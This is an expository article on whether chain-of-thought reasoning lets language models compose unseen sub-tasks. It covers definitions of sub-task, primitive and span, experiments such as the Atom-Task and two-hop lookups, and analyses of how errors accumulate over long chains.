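# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning can compose sub-tasks never seen in training

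## What is a sub-task, and when does it count as never seen?

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Asked to find z = 2(u + v) when u = 12 and v = 13, a model might write that 12 + 13 = 25 and that 2 × 25 = 50, then answer 50. Each step carries out a smaller operation, called a sub-task, and the second step uses the result of the first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), much of the recent progress in AI has come from training models to write out such steps and giving them more computation to do so, whereas earlier progress came mostly from larger models and more data.

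Working in steps is appealing partly because a problem can be new as a whole while every piece of it is familiar. For example, we would hope that a model that can add and double can also handle any mixture of the two. But such a mixture can be new in several ways. It may be longer than any in the training data, doubling may have appeared there only as a one-step exercise, or doubling may never have appeared at all. Researchers study all of these cases under the name of compositional generalisation. They call a test problem out of distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training data, but the term applies to all three cases and so doesn't distinguish between them.

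### How a model comes to write steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or short runs of digits. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model produces a chain of thought through this same loop. The "25" in the example is an intermediate result only in the sense that it is now in the text and the model can use it in every later prediction.

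The model acquires its probabilities in stages. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to improve its predictions. The model learns language, facts, and whatever arithmetic it can pick up from examples in the text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate worked examples, which can teach it to set out a solution in a particular format. These examples can be machine-generated. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated ten solutions to each problem and kept the ones whose final answer was right.

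Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Kong and colleagues rewarded the model only for a correct final answer, not for individual steps, so whole chains that happened to reach the correct answer became more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model anything new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. On problems no longer than those in pretraining, reinforcement learning made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of 128 attempts would. On longer problems it did raise that chance, as long as the problems used for reinforcement learning were just beyond the pretraining range. So reinforcement learning can make existing abilities more reliable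 or extend them, depending on the data.

### State, sub-task, composition

The most explicit vocabulary for all this comes from Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, a paper they revised in 2025. They split a prompt into an initial state, which is the information it supplies, and a task. In the running example the initial state x₀ is "u = 12, v = 13" and the task λ is to find z. An update rule, written Λ, takes a state and a task and returns the state that results from doing the task correctly:

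Λ(x₀, λ) = "u = 12, v = 13, z = 50".

The final answer Y is the part of this that the prompt asked for, "z = 50". Λ stands for correct execution. Ton and colleagues use a separate symbol, Λᴹ, for what a given model does with the same state and task, and the two can differ.

Finding z takes two sub-tasks, addition (λ₁) and doubling (λ₂), and Ton and colleagues write their composition as λ₁ ∘ λ₂. The leftmost task runs first. (Mathematicians usually read the symbol the other way round, so this is easy to trip over.) They call an update rule compositionally consistent if, for every state and every pair of tasks,

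Λ(x₀, λ₁ ∘ λ₂) = Λ(Λ(x₀, λ₁), λ₂).

The left side treats "add, then double" as a single task. On the right side, the rule first adds, which puts 25 into the state, and then doubles that value. The two sides must be equal, and they are probability distributions because some prompts have more than one right response. In a longer chain, the state after step t is Xₜ = Λ(Xₜ₋₁, λₜ).

Correct arithmetic always satisfies consistency, but a model might not. For example, a model would violate it if it could produce 50 directly but made mistakes when doubling a 25 it had written itself. Ton and colleagues assume that the model's rule Λᴹ is also consistent.

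Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, treat a state as the text itself. In their account, the same predictor reads the current text, writes a block of new tokens, and then reads the text again with that block attached. Whatever a step needs must therefore be in the text when the step begins, and they tested how much this matters. In their Atom-Task, a model applies a list of operations, such as reversing or rotating, to a string of symbols. In the full format, each line of the chain repeats the current string and the operations still to do. When they removed that bookkeeping, average accuracy fell from 85% to 68% on seven-step problems, but only from 97% to 96% on three-step problems.

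A sub-task is a change from one state to the next, regardless of the mechanism that produces it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) illustrates why the definition should leave the mechanism out. It examined the internal workings of a Claude model as the model added 36 and 59 without writing any steps, and found parallel pathways, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Both accounts describe the same sub-task, addition, carried out by different mechanisms.

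### Primitives and span

Some sub-tasks are built from others. Ton and colleagues call a set of tasks primitive if every task under consideration breaks down into members of the set, and a given task always breaks down into the same members, though their order may vary. For example, one can compute 2 × (12 + 13) by adding first (25, then 50) or by doubling both numbers first (24 and 26, then 50), and both ways use addition and doubling. Including "quadruple" in the set as well would make it no longer primitive, because quadrupling would then break down both into itself and into two doublings.

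An operation is primitive only relative to a chosen set of basic operations. For example, addition is a sensible primitive for algebra problems, but in a study of long addition it is a composition of column sums and carries.

The span of a set of tasks is everything that can be done by performing a finite sequence of tasks from the set, with repeats allowed. Suppose the training data contain only two sub-tasks: "add", which replaces the current numbers with their sum, and "double", which doubles each current number. Here is the span when the starting numbers are u and v.

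| Task | Sequence that does it | In the span? |
|---|---|---|
| 2(u + v) | add, double | yes |
| 8(u + v) | add, double, double, double | yes |
| 3(u + v) | none, if each step sees only the latest result | depends |
| v − u | none | no |
| u × v | none | no |

Subtraction is outside the span because adding and doubling never make positive numbers smaller. Every number reachable from 12 and 13 is at least 12, so 13 − 12 = 1 can't be reached. Multiplication is also outside the span, because a task in the span needs one fixed sequence of steps that works for every input. Any fixed sequence of additions and doublings gives a fixed multiple of u plus a fixed multiple of v, which cannot equal u × v for every input. Adding up thirteen twelves does give 12 × 13, but the number of additions in that method depends on v.

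In the row for 3(u + v), the answer depends on which numbers a step may add. After the first addition the model has 25, and repeated doubling gives 50, 100 and 200, but never 75. The 25 is still in the text, though, so the model can get 75 if a step may add that 25 to 50. (Doubling is then no longer a primitive, because it is just adding a number to itself.) Kong and colleagues treat this choice of inputs as something a model has to learn separately. They distinguish skills, which are local operations, from routing mechanisms, which determine which earlier results a step receives. Their test problems combine 24 skills for transforming strings with 10 routing mechanisms. One of these passes only the first step's output to the third step, while another passes the outputs of both earlier steps. A problem can therefore be new because of its routing, even if the model has seen every skill in it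 during training.

Ton and colleagues compare primitives to the basis vectors of linear algebra, which one can scale and add to build any vector in a space. The comparison fits in that no combination of basis vectors can reach a direction they don't cover. But primitives differ from vectors in two ways. Vectors add up to the same thing in any order, while the order of primitives can change the result. For example, taking 25, adding 3 and then doubling gives 56, but doubling before adding 3 gives 53. A vector space also contains the reverse of each of its vectors, whereas being able to double a number doesn't mean being able to halve it.

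Ton and colleagues call a task unidentifiable in a set of tasks if it is outside the set's span. With only "add" and "double" in training, subtraction and multiplication are unidentifiable. The term makes sense if the training tasks are treated as evidence about the rule. Once a compositionally consistent rule is settled for addition and doubling, it is settled for everything in their span, but two rules could agree on every sum and every doubling and still disagree on subtraction. Ton and colleagues separately assume that a model can execute only tasks in the span of its training tasks. This claim about model behavior doesn't follow from the definition, and experiments could contradict it. A model can also fail on tasks in the span, since models make mistakes even on tasks they have learned.

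### The same sub-task on different inputs

The definitions so far treat "addition" as one thing that is either in the training data or not, which Ton and colleagues concede is too simple. A model might add 2-digit numbers reliably and fail on 10-digit ones, so they suggest calling addition unidentifiable for a particular distribution of initial states, such as those with 10-digit numbers. They leave this dependence implicit in the rest of the paper.

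For the example they cite *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), but that paper found something slightly different. Razeghi and colleagues tested only operands of up to two digits, and compared numbers that are common in the pretraining text with rarer ones. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B was 78 percentage points more accurate at multiplication when the first number came from the most frequent tenth than when it came from the least frequent tenth. For addition the gap was 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers had appeared millions of times. This is strong evidence that success depends on the input, but it doesn't show whether length matters.

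*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) later gave leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most were already making errors at 20 digits. Accuracy falls faster in multiplication, at least in small models. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 E2B was right 40% of the time when multiplying two 2-digit numbers and 0.8% of the time when multiplying a 3-digit number by a 4-digit one.

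These results fit the general idea of Ton and colleagues' remark, but not its exact terms. Identifiability is a yes-or-no property, and the addition data show no apparent boundary between lengths a model can handle and lengths it can't. Accuracy declines with length, but unevenly. GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, apparently because its tokens hold up to three digits each. What counts as a missing sub-task also depends on how finely the work is divided. Asking for only the sum of two 50-digit numbers treats fifty column sums, with their carries, as one step. A model that fails there may well know every column sum it needs, in which case it fails because the chain of unwritten steps is too long, not because it never learned addition.

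The problem often disappears outside such tests because production models tend to use a tool for large calculations. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, most of the errors went away, and the rest occurred when the model didn't use the tool or copied its output incorrectly. Using the tool changed the sub-tasks from adding to writing a short program and copying a number.

### Three ways of being new

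With these terms in hand, the situations from the beginning can be stated more exactly. A chain can ask for:

- (a) a new order or length of sub-tasks that training did show in chains, as when the training chains run "add, double" and the test runs "add, double, double, double";
- (b) a sub-task that training showed alone but never in a chain, as when every doubling exercise in the data was a single step;
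- (c) a sub-task that was absent from training, as when the data have only adding and doubling and the problem calls for halving.

The span does not distinguish (a) from (b). One-step exercises put doubling in the set of training tasks just as fully as chains do, so every sequence that contains it is in the span. Only an experiment can show whether a model treats the two cases alike, and Liang and colleagues designed theirs to test this. For (a), they trained on chains of three or five operations and tested on chains of up to nine. For (b), they removed each of their five operations in turn from every multi-step chain in the training data but kept it in the single-step examples.

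In case (c), a sub-task that is absent from the training data may still be identifiable. Quadrupling, for example, may never occur in the data under any name, but it is still in the span because it can be done as two doublings. Halving is both absent and outside the span. An absent sub-task can therefore be built from finer ones in principle if it is in the span, but by definition not otherwise.

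A sub-task can be absent from one round of a model's training and present in another, and an experimenter usually controls only the later rounds. In one experiment, Kong and colleagues removed 8 of their 24 skills from reinforcement learning, but the models had already practised all 24 in supervised fine-tuning. In another, they left 4 skills out of supervised fine-tuning and included the full set in reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a finished model whose pretraining had probably included a good deal of reversing and substituting. Developers disclose little about their training data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so for most models an outsider can establish that a sub-task was absent from fine-tuning but can only guess about pretraining.

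Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch on data they generate themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did. They varied how often a second story setting (such as a school with teachers instead of a zoo with animals) appeared in pretraining, always in problems of just two operations. They then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, half of it in the second setting. Models with none of that setting in pretraining, or with 0.1%, did not learn to carry their arithmetic over to it. Models with 1% did, on problems of up to twenty operations. The experiment varied the setting and not the sub-task, but it suggests that a definition of "absent" may need to specify a minimum frequency as well as a training stage, since the models with 0.1% exposure failed to transfer, as did those with none.

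## Can a model chain known sub-tasks in orders and lengths it never saw?

Early evidence that a model can do this came from changing the prompt, not the training. In the SCAN benchmark, a system translates English commands into sequences of actions, so "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. The test commands in its "length split" need longer action sequences than any in the training set, and models trained on that set did poorly. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2023) instead gave a GPT-3 model 14 worked commands in the prompt, without training it on that set. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model got 16.2% of the test commands right. In the least-to-most method, 8 more examples showed the model how to split each command into shorter ones, which it then solved in turn with its earlier answers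 in the prompt. It got 99.7% right that way.

The 14 examples covered the meaning of every word in SCAN, so only the combinations and lengths were new. The method worked less well on joining the last letters of the words in a list. With two- and three-word lists as examples in the prompt, accuracy on twelve-word lists was 74.0%, against 31.8% for an ordinary chain of thought. The model rarely got a word's last letter wrong. Most errors came from dropping or adding a letter when extending the answer, the only step whose input grows with the list.

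Since then, researchers have mostly studied training, where they can control what the model has seen, and their results conflict. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the evidence on longer problems as mixed. Liang and colleagues give the most explicit account of why chaining should work.

### One predictor, applied T times

The argument starts from a single predictor that writes every step as a block of k tokens. After T steps, the last block is the answer. To solve a nine-step problem, the predictor therefore performs nine steps that it may already do well individually, even if the training data contained no nine-step problems.

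To say how well, Liang and colleagues use a loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct token, averaged over the k tokens of a block. They cap it at a value B so that one terrible prediction can't dominate the average. For example, if every probability below 0.01 counts as 0.01, then B = log 100 ≈ 4.6. The average loss over all problems is called the risk. Let Rᵢ be the risk at step i when everything written before it is correct, and let R_final be the risk on the last block when the model has written the whole chain itself. Their first theorem is

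R_final ≤ (B·k / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T).

The proof follows a chain up to its first error:

1. Until that error, the model's text is identical to the correct text, so the model is working from exactly the states on which the Rᵢ are defined.
2. The software always picks the most probable token. If that token is wrong, the correct one had a probability of at most 1/2, which costs at least log 2 on that token and at least (log 2)/k on the block's average. So the chance of an error at step i, starting from a correct state, is at most k·Rᵢ / log 2.
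3. A chain has at most one first error. The chance of any error is therefore the sum, over the steps, of the chance that the first error happens there, and step 2 limits each of these.
4. Once an error has happened, the proof assumes the worst and charges the full B.

None of this requires errors at different steps to be independent. They could all fall on the same few hard problems, or each could make the next more likely, and the sum would still be an upper limit. (Multiplying the accuracies of the steps, by contrast, needs an assumption about how errors are related.)

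Suppose that B = 4.6, each step is a single token, and each of nine steps has a risk of 0.01. The bound on the loss is then 4.6/0.693 × 0.09 ≈ 0.60, compared with a maximum possible loss of 4.6. Each step goes wrong at most 1.4% of the time, and the whole chain at most 13% of the time. But with ten tokens per step, the bound becomes 6.0, which is above the maximum loss and therefore uninformative. The risk is averaged over tokens, so one wrong token in a block of ten raises it only a tenth as much, and the same risk can allow ten times as many errors. Steps in real chains usually run to more than ten tokens, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why reusing a reliable step works than for predicting accuracy.

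Liang and colleagues construct a task in which each step fails with a small probability and any failure carries through to the answer. The final risk in this task is at least half the sum of the step risks, so a better proof couldn't remove the bound's growth with the number of steps.

Their second theorem concerns estimating the true Rᵢ, which is unknown, from the average loss on n training examples of each step. Analysing the T steps separately gives a possible gap between the two that grows like T/√n. But because one predictor serves every step, all nT examples can be pooled, and the gap then grows only like √(T/n), so nine times as many steps triples it. This theorem does assume that the training examples are independent of each other. Successive steps of one training chain are not, and Liang and colleagues call the assumption an idealisation. The slower growth also requires n examples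 for every step. If a fixed total is divided among the steps, the gap again grows in proportion to T.

The constants are large too. For nine one-token steps with the same cap and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone stays above 4.6 until each step has about 31,000 examples. Liang and colleagues' main experiment used about 5,000 steps in total, but the models did far better than the theorem could guarantee.

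### Five operations on a string

That experiment is the Atom-Task. Its strings are built from six Greek letters, and its five operations are Reverse, Substitute (swap α with β, γ with δ, and ε with ω), Duplicate (double every symbol), Deduplicate (remove consecutive repeats) and Rotate (move the first symbol to the end). For example, Duplicate turns αβγ into ααββγγ, Rotate then gives αββγγα, and Deduplicate then gives αβγα.

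Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on three datasets, each with about 5,000 operations in total. One had only single steps, one had chains of three, and one mixed chains of three with chains of five. The chains of five used at most two different operations. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model to give the final string without writing any steps. Each figure below is the accuracy on 500 new problems, averaged over three training runs.

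| Training data | Writes steps? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Chains of 3 | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Chains of 3 and 5 | yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Single steps | no | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Chains of 3 | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Chains of 3 and 5 | no | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

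The model that trained on chains of three and five solved nine-step problems 90.4% of the time, which is strong evidence that chaining can extend past the training lengths. It's also somewhat more than the first theorem covers. The theorem needs training data from the same states that the test chains pass through, but a nine-step problem opens with a list of nine operations, and no training chain listed more than five. (Liang and colleagues have an extra term for such mismatches.)

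Training on chains also helped more than training on single operations. When Liang and colleagues cut the three-step data to a tenth, or about 167 chains, the model still scored 78.0% at five steps and 58.7% at seven, well above the model trained on 5,000 single operations. Presumably Qwen3-4B could nearly do the operations already and mostly needed to learn to apply them in sequence.

The single-step result is harder to interpret because the prompt may have shown the model a chain of steps. The scores for three-step training match those that Liang and colleagues list for prompts containing one worked example. Without an example, accuracy at seven steps was 82.5% instead of 88.9%. They may have prompted the single-step model the same way.

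On grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 79.2% after training on worked solutions and 19.4% after training on answers alone. The training and test problems came from the same family, so the gap shows the value of writing out steps but is weak evidence about whether the model can combine sub-tasks in new ways.

### What a line of the chain has to contain

Accuracy on seven-step Atom-Task problems fell by about 18 points when each line no longer included the current string and the remaining operations. Liang and colleagues take this as confirmation that each written state must contain everything the next step needs. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. In one of the five conditions, accuracy averaged 61% with a standard deviation of 20 points.

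But the missing information was probably still in the model's context, since the prompt lists every operation and the previous line ends with the current string. If so, the model did worse because it had to retrieve that information from further back and track how many operations it had done.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond In-Distribution Success* that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, has trouble using text far from the token it is writing, so a chain should copy whatever a step needs to just before that step. On a task of recovering equations from data and then using them, models trained with such copies solved 94.7% of problems with new numbers of variables and equations, against 12.6% for models trained without them. Copying also raised accuracy on familiar kinds of problems from 43.6% to 97.4%, so part of the gain on new problems came from making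 the task easier to learn rather than from better generalisation.

Wang and colleagues' main experiments varied how many steps the training chains contained. In one task, a small transformer counted the routes along a line of open and blocked positions. It trained on lengths of 20 and 40 and was tested on length 30, where it scored 81% after training on full chains and 21% after training on answers alone. On a second task, finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers, the scores were 75% and 14%. Training on ten million examples without steps raised accuracy at the new lengths to only about 30%. When the researchers deleted steps at random from the training chains, models that saw at least 70% of the steps generalised better than those that saw 30% to 50%. The test lengths lay between the training lengths, so these results are weaker evidence about longer problems than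 the Atom-Task results.

Smaller steps are not always better. A chain with random gaps differs from one with consistently larger steps, because the gaps make the model do two or three steps at once at unpredictable points. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared consistent step sizes by having GPT-5.4 divide maths problems into either 3 large milestones or 8 to 10 small ones, then having a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, work from these plans. In each of two test conditions, the coarse and fine plans led to the same outcome for 28 of 33 families of problems. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) proposes a theory in which the best chain length gets shorter as models become more capable. That would fit both results, because a small transformer trained from scratch needs every step, while a stronger model can do several at once.

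### Two lookups in a row

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, looked inside a network to find out why writing an intermediate result helps so much. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and trained small transformers on facts such as "entity 1 has relation A to entity 2". A two-step question asks for the entity at the end of two such links, such as from Lima to Peru and then from Peru to the Andes. The training data included every fact, but two-step questions for only 95% of them. The test used pairs of relations that had never occurred together in training.

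An eight-layer model trained only on answers never learned to handle the new pairs, even after millions of training steps. When the training chains also named the middle entity, the model was nearly perfect on familiar pairs within about 4,000 steps and then learned the new ones. A two-layer version reached 99.4% on the new pairs.

Yao and colleagues then read what each layer was predicting, and swapped in activity from other inputs to see which parts affected the answer. In the model that wrote its steps, the middle entity appeared at layer 3 for familiar pairs and layer 5 for new ones. After the model wrote the entity down, the second lookup started from the bottom layer with that entity as input. A model that doesn't write the entity has to do the second lookup in the remaining layers. Yao and colleagues suggest that this fails on new pairs because different layers represent the same entity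 differently.

Larger models show a similar problem. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a model found the middle entity but its later layers often didn't use it. But *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B could combine two new facts without writing any steps if they had appeared in the same training document or were together in the prompt.

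Yao and colleagues explain their results with a theory that has a different starting point from Liang and colleagues'. It bounds the generalisation error by two distances: how far the first steps at test are from the first steps in training, and how far the second steps are, given the first. If training covers both kinds of step, both distances can shrink to zero even though the pair of steps is new. The theorem doesn't show that training will achieve this, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

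Errors in the training data had different effects in the two groups' experiments. When Yao and colleagues put wrong entities into both steps of 5% of their two-step training chains, accuracy on new pairs dropped to 53.7%. In the Atom-Task, corrupting 20% of the steps made almost no difference. One plausible reason is that reversing a string is a single rule with thousands of training examples, so a few bad ones don't matter much, whereas an invented fact follows no rule and a wrong chain directly contradicts it.

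### Where the order comes from

An Atom-Task prompt lists the operations in order, so the model only has to carry out the given plan. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) separated carrying out a plan from finding one. In their task, letters have values that depend on each other. For example, B might always be A plus 1, and C always B plus 2. The training sequences contained short pieces of a chain of letters, mixed with irrelevant letters with random values. In the test, the model had to produce the full chain, which was up to 15 letters long.

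With no worked example in the prompt, the models almost never produced the right letters, but they computed the next value almost perfectly when Yin and Wang supplied the correct letters up to that point. Adding one example of the full chain, with different numbers, raised accuracy sharply. The models could copy the order from the example and compute the values themselves, even though neither the full chain nor an example of it had appeared in training. This worked well only if the training pieces were at least about 0.3 times as long as the full chain and the network had at least two layers.

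The experiment's design partly explains the failure without examples, since training that always includes irrelevant letters does little to teach a model to leave them out. But the other experiments also separate finding the order of steps from carrying them out. Zhou and colleagues got their large gain on SCAN by adding a separate stage to find the order, and the relations in Yao and colleagues' questions are already in sequence. High accuracy in these studies shows that models can execute new sequences of known steps. A word problem also requires the model to work out which steps to take, and it could fail at that even if it can execute them.

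When the order is given or can be inferred from examples, a model may need to see only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Five operations make 5⁹, or nearly two million, nine-step sequences. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, proved that for tasks made of T steps, each chosen from D operations, training on roughly D tasks can be enough in principle to generalise to all Dᵀ. They also found such generalisation in transformers that wrote out their steps on parity problems (whether the number of ones is odd or even), and in arithmetic and translation. The result assumes a fixed number of steps, so it applies to new orders but not new lengths. Coverage in training isn't always enough, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work by Chang and colleagues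 on tasks where it fails.

The training method can also matter. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found that models trained by supervised fine-tuning relied too heavily on the combinations that were common in their training data. Models trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for the final output did better on unseen combinations, especially complex ones. Liang and colleagues' theorems cover only supervised training, so they don't explain this difference.

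### When longer chains fail

New lengths have proved harder than new orders. Yao and colleagues' models handled new pairs of relations well but could not answer three-step questions after training on one- and two-step questions. They succeeded when the researchers split each three-step question into two overlapping two-step questions. Adding three-step questions to the training data also worked, raising accuracy above 90%.

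This seems to conflict with the Atom-Task result, where training on three steps carried over to nine, but the setups differ in at least two ways that could explain it. Qwen3-4B had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, including many procedures of different lengths, while Yao and colleagues' models were trained only on invented facts. Also, each line of an Atom-Task chain lists the remaining operations, so the model can always do the first one and stop when the list is empty. The two-step chains contain only entities, and the model can succeed in training by learning that the answer is always the second entity it writes. No experiment here varies one of these factors while holding the other fixed.

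A model can also learn the length of its training examples as part of the task. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), models trained on strings of four elements did very well on strings of that length, but did worse the more the test length differed from four. They often added or removed tokens in their reasoning chains to match the training length.

Theory gives reasons to expect failures on long enough chains. A transformer that writes steps can in principle carry out any computation, but that doesn't mean it can learn a procedure from short chains that stays correct on long ones. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied this stricter requirement in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They found that transformers with a fixed set of tokens and the standard ways of marking position can meet it only for problems in the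 class TC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Under these conditions, the ability to carry out any computation by writing steps does not extend to procedures that must be learned from short chains and stay correct on long ones.

Kraus and colleagues identify two obstacles: copying text repeatedly and finding the most recent occurrence of something. To copy ααββαα in the Atom-Task, a model has to know which α it has reached, and with only six symbols, many places look identical. It also has to use the latest version of the string, not an earlier one. The dropped and added letters in Zhou and colleagues' last-letter task look like the same kind of copying error. Kraus and colleagues propose letting the vocabulary grow with the problem, so that the chain can mark each place with a unique "signpost" token. In theory this removes the barrier,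 and in their experiments signposts improved accuracy on longer versions of hard problems.

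## Do errors at successive steps behave as if they were independent?

Even a model that has learned the right procedure can slip at any step, and a longer chain gives it more chances to do so. A common argument turns this into a formula. By the rules of probability, the chance that all L steps of a chain are correct is always a product:

P(all correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, if step 1 was) × … × P(step L correct, if all earlier steps were).

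If errors are independent, it makes no difference how the earlier steps went, and the "if" clauses drop out. If the error rate is also constant, every factor is the same number p, and the product is pᴸ. And if a chain never recovers from a wrong step, the final answer is correct only when every step is, so pᴸ is also the model's accuracy. The formula needs all three assumptions: independent errors, a constant error rate and no recovery. (The risk bound of Liang and colleagues needs none of them.)

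With p = 0.99, the formula gives 90% accuracy for 10 steps and 37% for 100. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a small increase in p also makes much longer chains manageable. Accuracy falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, so raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases that number from 69 to 693.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. If every token in a 1,000-token chain is a step with p = 0.999, accuracy is 37%. But *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the others become easier to predict as the text grows. If errors could occur at only 50 of the 1,000 tokens, with the same p, accuracy would be 95%.

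Dependence between errors doesn't necessarily lower accuracy over the whole problem. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time. It gets both right 81% of the time if the errors are independent, but 90% of the time if both steps fail on the same problems. So when a model does worse than pᴸ, clustered errors alone can't be the reason.

### The claim of exponential decay

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in March 2023 that errors build up exponentially in models that write one token at a time. Sinha and colleagues cite his slides, one of which is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", for assumptions like those above. In May 2023, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues) supported LeCun's claim with experiments and proofs. The paper tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible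 and no two are neighbours. Accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. After fine-tuning on worked steps, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Steps that were wrong only because of an earlier mistake usually outnumbered steps that introduced a new one.

Dziri and colleagues also proved two theorems. One covers separate applications of the same operation and simply assumes that their errors are independent. The other covers an operation that works on its own previous result, and it allows for recovery. Let ε be the chance of an error when the previous result is right, c the chance that a wrong result is followed by a right one, and sₙ the accuracy after n steps. A right result can follow either a right or a wrong one, so

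sₙ = (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁).

In a long chain, accuracy settles at c/(c + ε), where ε is the probability that a correct chain goes wrong at a given step and c is the probability that a wrong one recovers. With ε = 0.02, accuracy falls to zero if there is no recovery, and levels off at 50% if c = 0.02 and at 90% if c = 0.18.

Dziri and colleagues treat c as an upper limit and argue that it is much smaller than ε, because a wrong input would lead to the right output only by luck. That is reasonable if the model never checks its work, but not if it does. The collapse to near zero therefore depends on the assumption that the model rarely recovers from errors, and doesn't follow from step-by-step generation alone.

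Their data contain an exception to the simple formula. On products of 4-digit and 2-digit numbers, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers came after at least one wrong step, so accuracy on the final answer was much higher than the share of chains without errors. They suspect that the model had memorised many products.

### A test on the Atom-Task

The Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a string, allows a direct test of the formula. The model trained only on single steps scored 91.8% on three-step problems. If the formula holds, p is the cube root of 0.918, or about 0.972, and we can use that value to predict scores on longer problems. The last column gives the value of p that would produce each measured score.

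| Steps | Formula | Measured | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.8% (used to set p) | 91.8% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 86.7% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| 7 | 81.9% | 36.3% | 86.5% |
| 9 | 77.4% | 22.3% | 84.6% |

At nine steps the prediction is 55 points too high, far more than the variation between training runs. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this, because the model would still solve easy problems at nine steps, and average accuracy would fall more slowly than the formula predicts.

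The formula also overestimates the accuracy of the models that trained on chains, but by less. It predicts about 98% at nine steps for the model trained on chains of three, which scored 79.3%. For the model trained on chains of three and five, it predicts about 96% from the five-step score, but the model scored 90.4%.

At least three things could cause the gap:

- **Longer inputs.** Three Duplicates with no Deduplicate make the string eight times as long. A longer string gives the model more symbols to copy and more chances to lose its place.
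- **Unfamiliar states.** The single-step training examples listed only one operation each, and the model never had several lines of its own work in front of it.
- **Errors that bring on further errors.** A wrong line might make the next line more likely to be wrong too.

The last of these is a weaker explanation than it looks. It can't affect a chain that is still correct, so it lowers the final score only by preventing recoveries from earlier errors. Some recoveries happen by accident in this task. For example, if the model writes an extra α next to another α, a later Deduplicate removes it.

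The scores can't separate these causes. As problems get longer, the strings, the lists of operations and the model's earlier text tend to grow together, and the score doesn't record where the first error occurred. Training on chains of three narrows the gap, but it also exposes the model to all these changes at once. One could separate the causes by varying the string length while keeping the list at one operation, or by deliberately putting errors into the model's earlier text. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) likewise argues that, for long tasks in general, a falling accuracy curve is evidence of how a system will perform in use but not of why it fails.

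### Error rates that rise with length

The Atom-Task is not unusual. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, 2025) had five leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeat a simple operation many times without tools. One task was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The formula failed for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed near perfect for short outputs, then fell faster than exponentially around a certain length, which ranged from 7 to 344 across the combinations.

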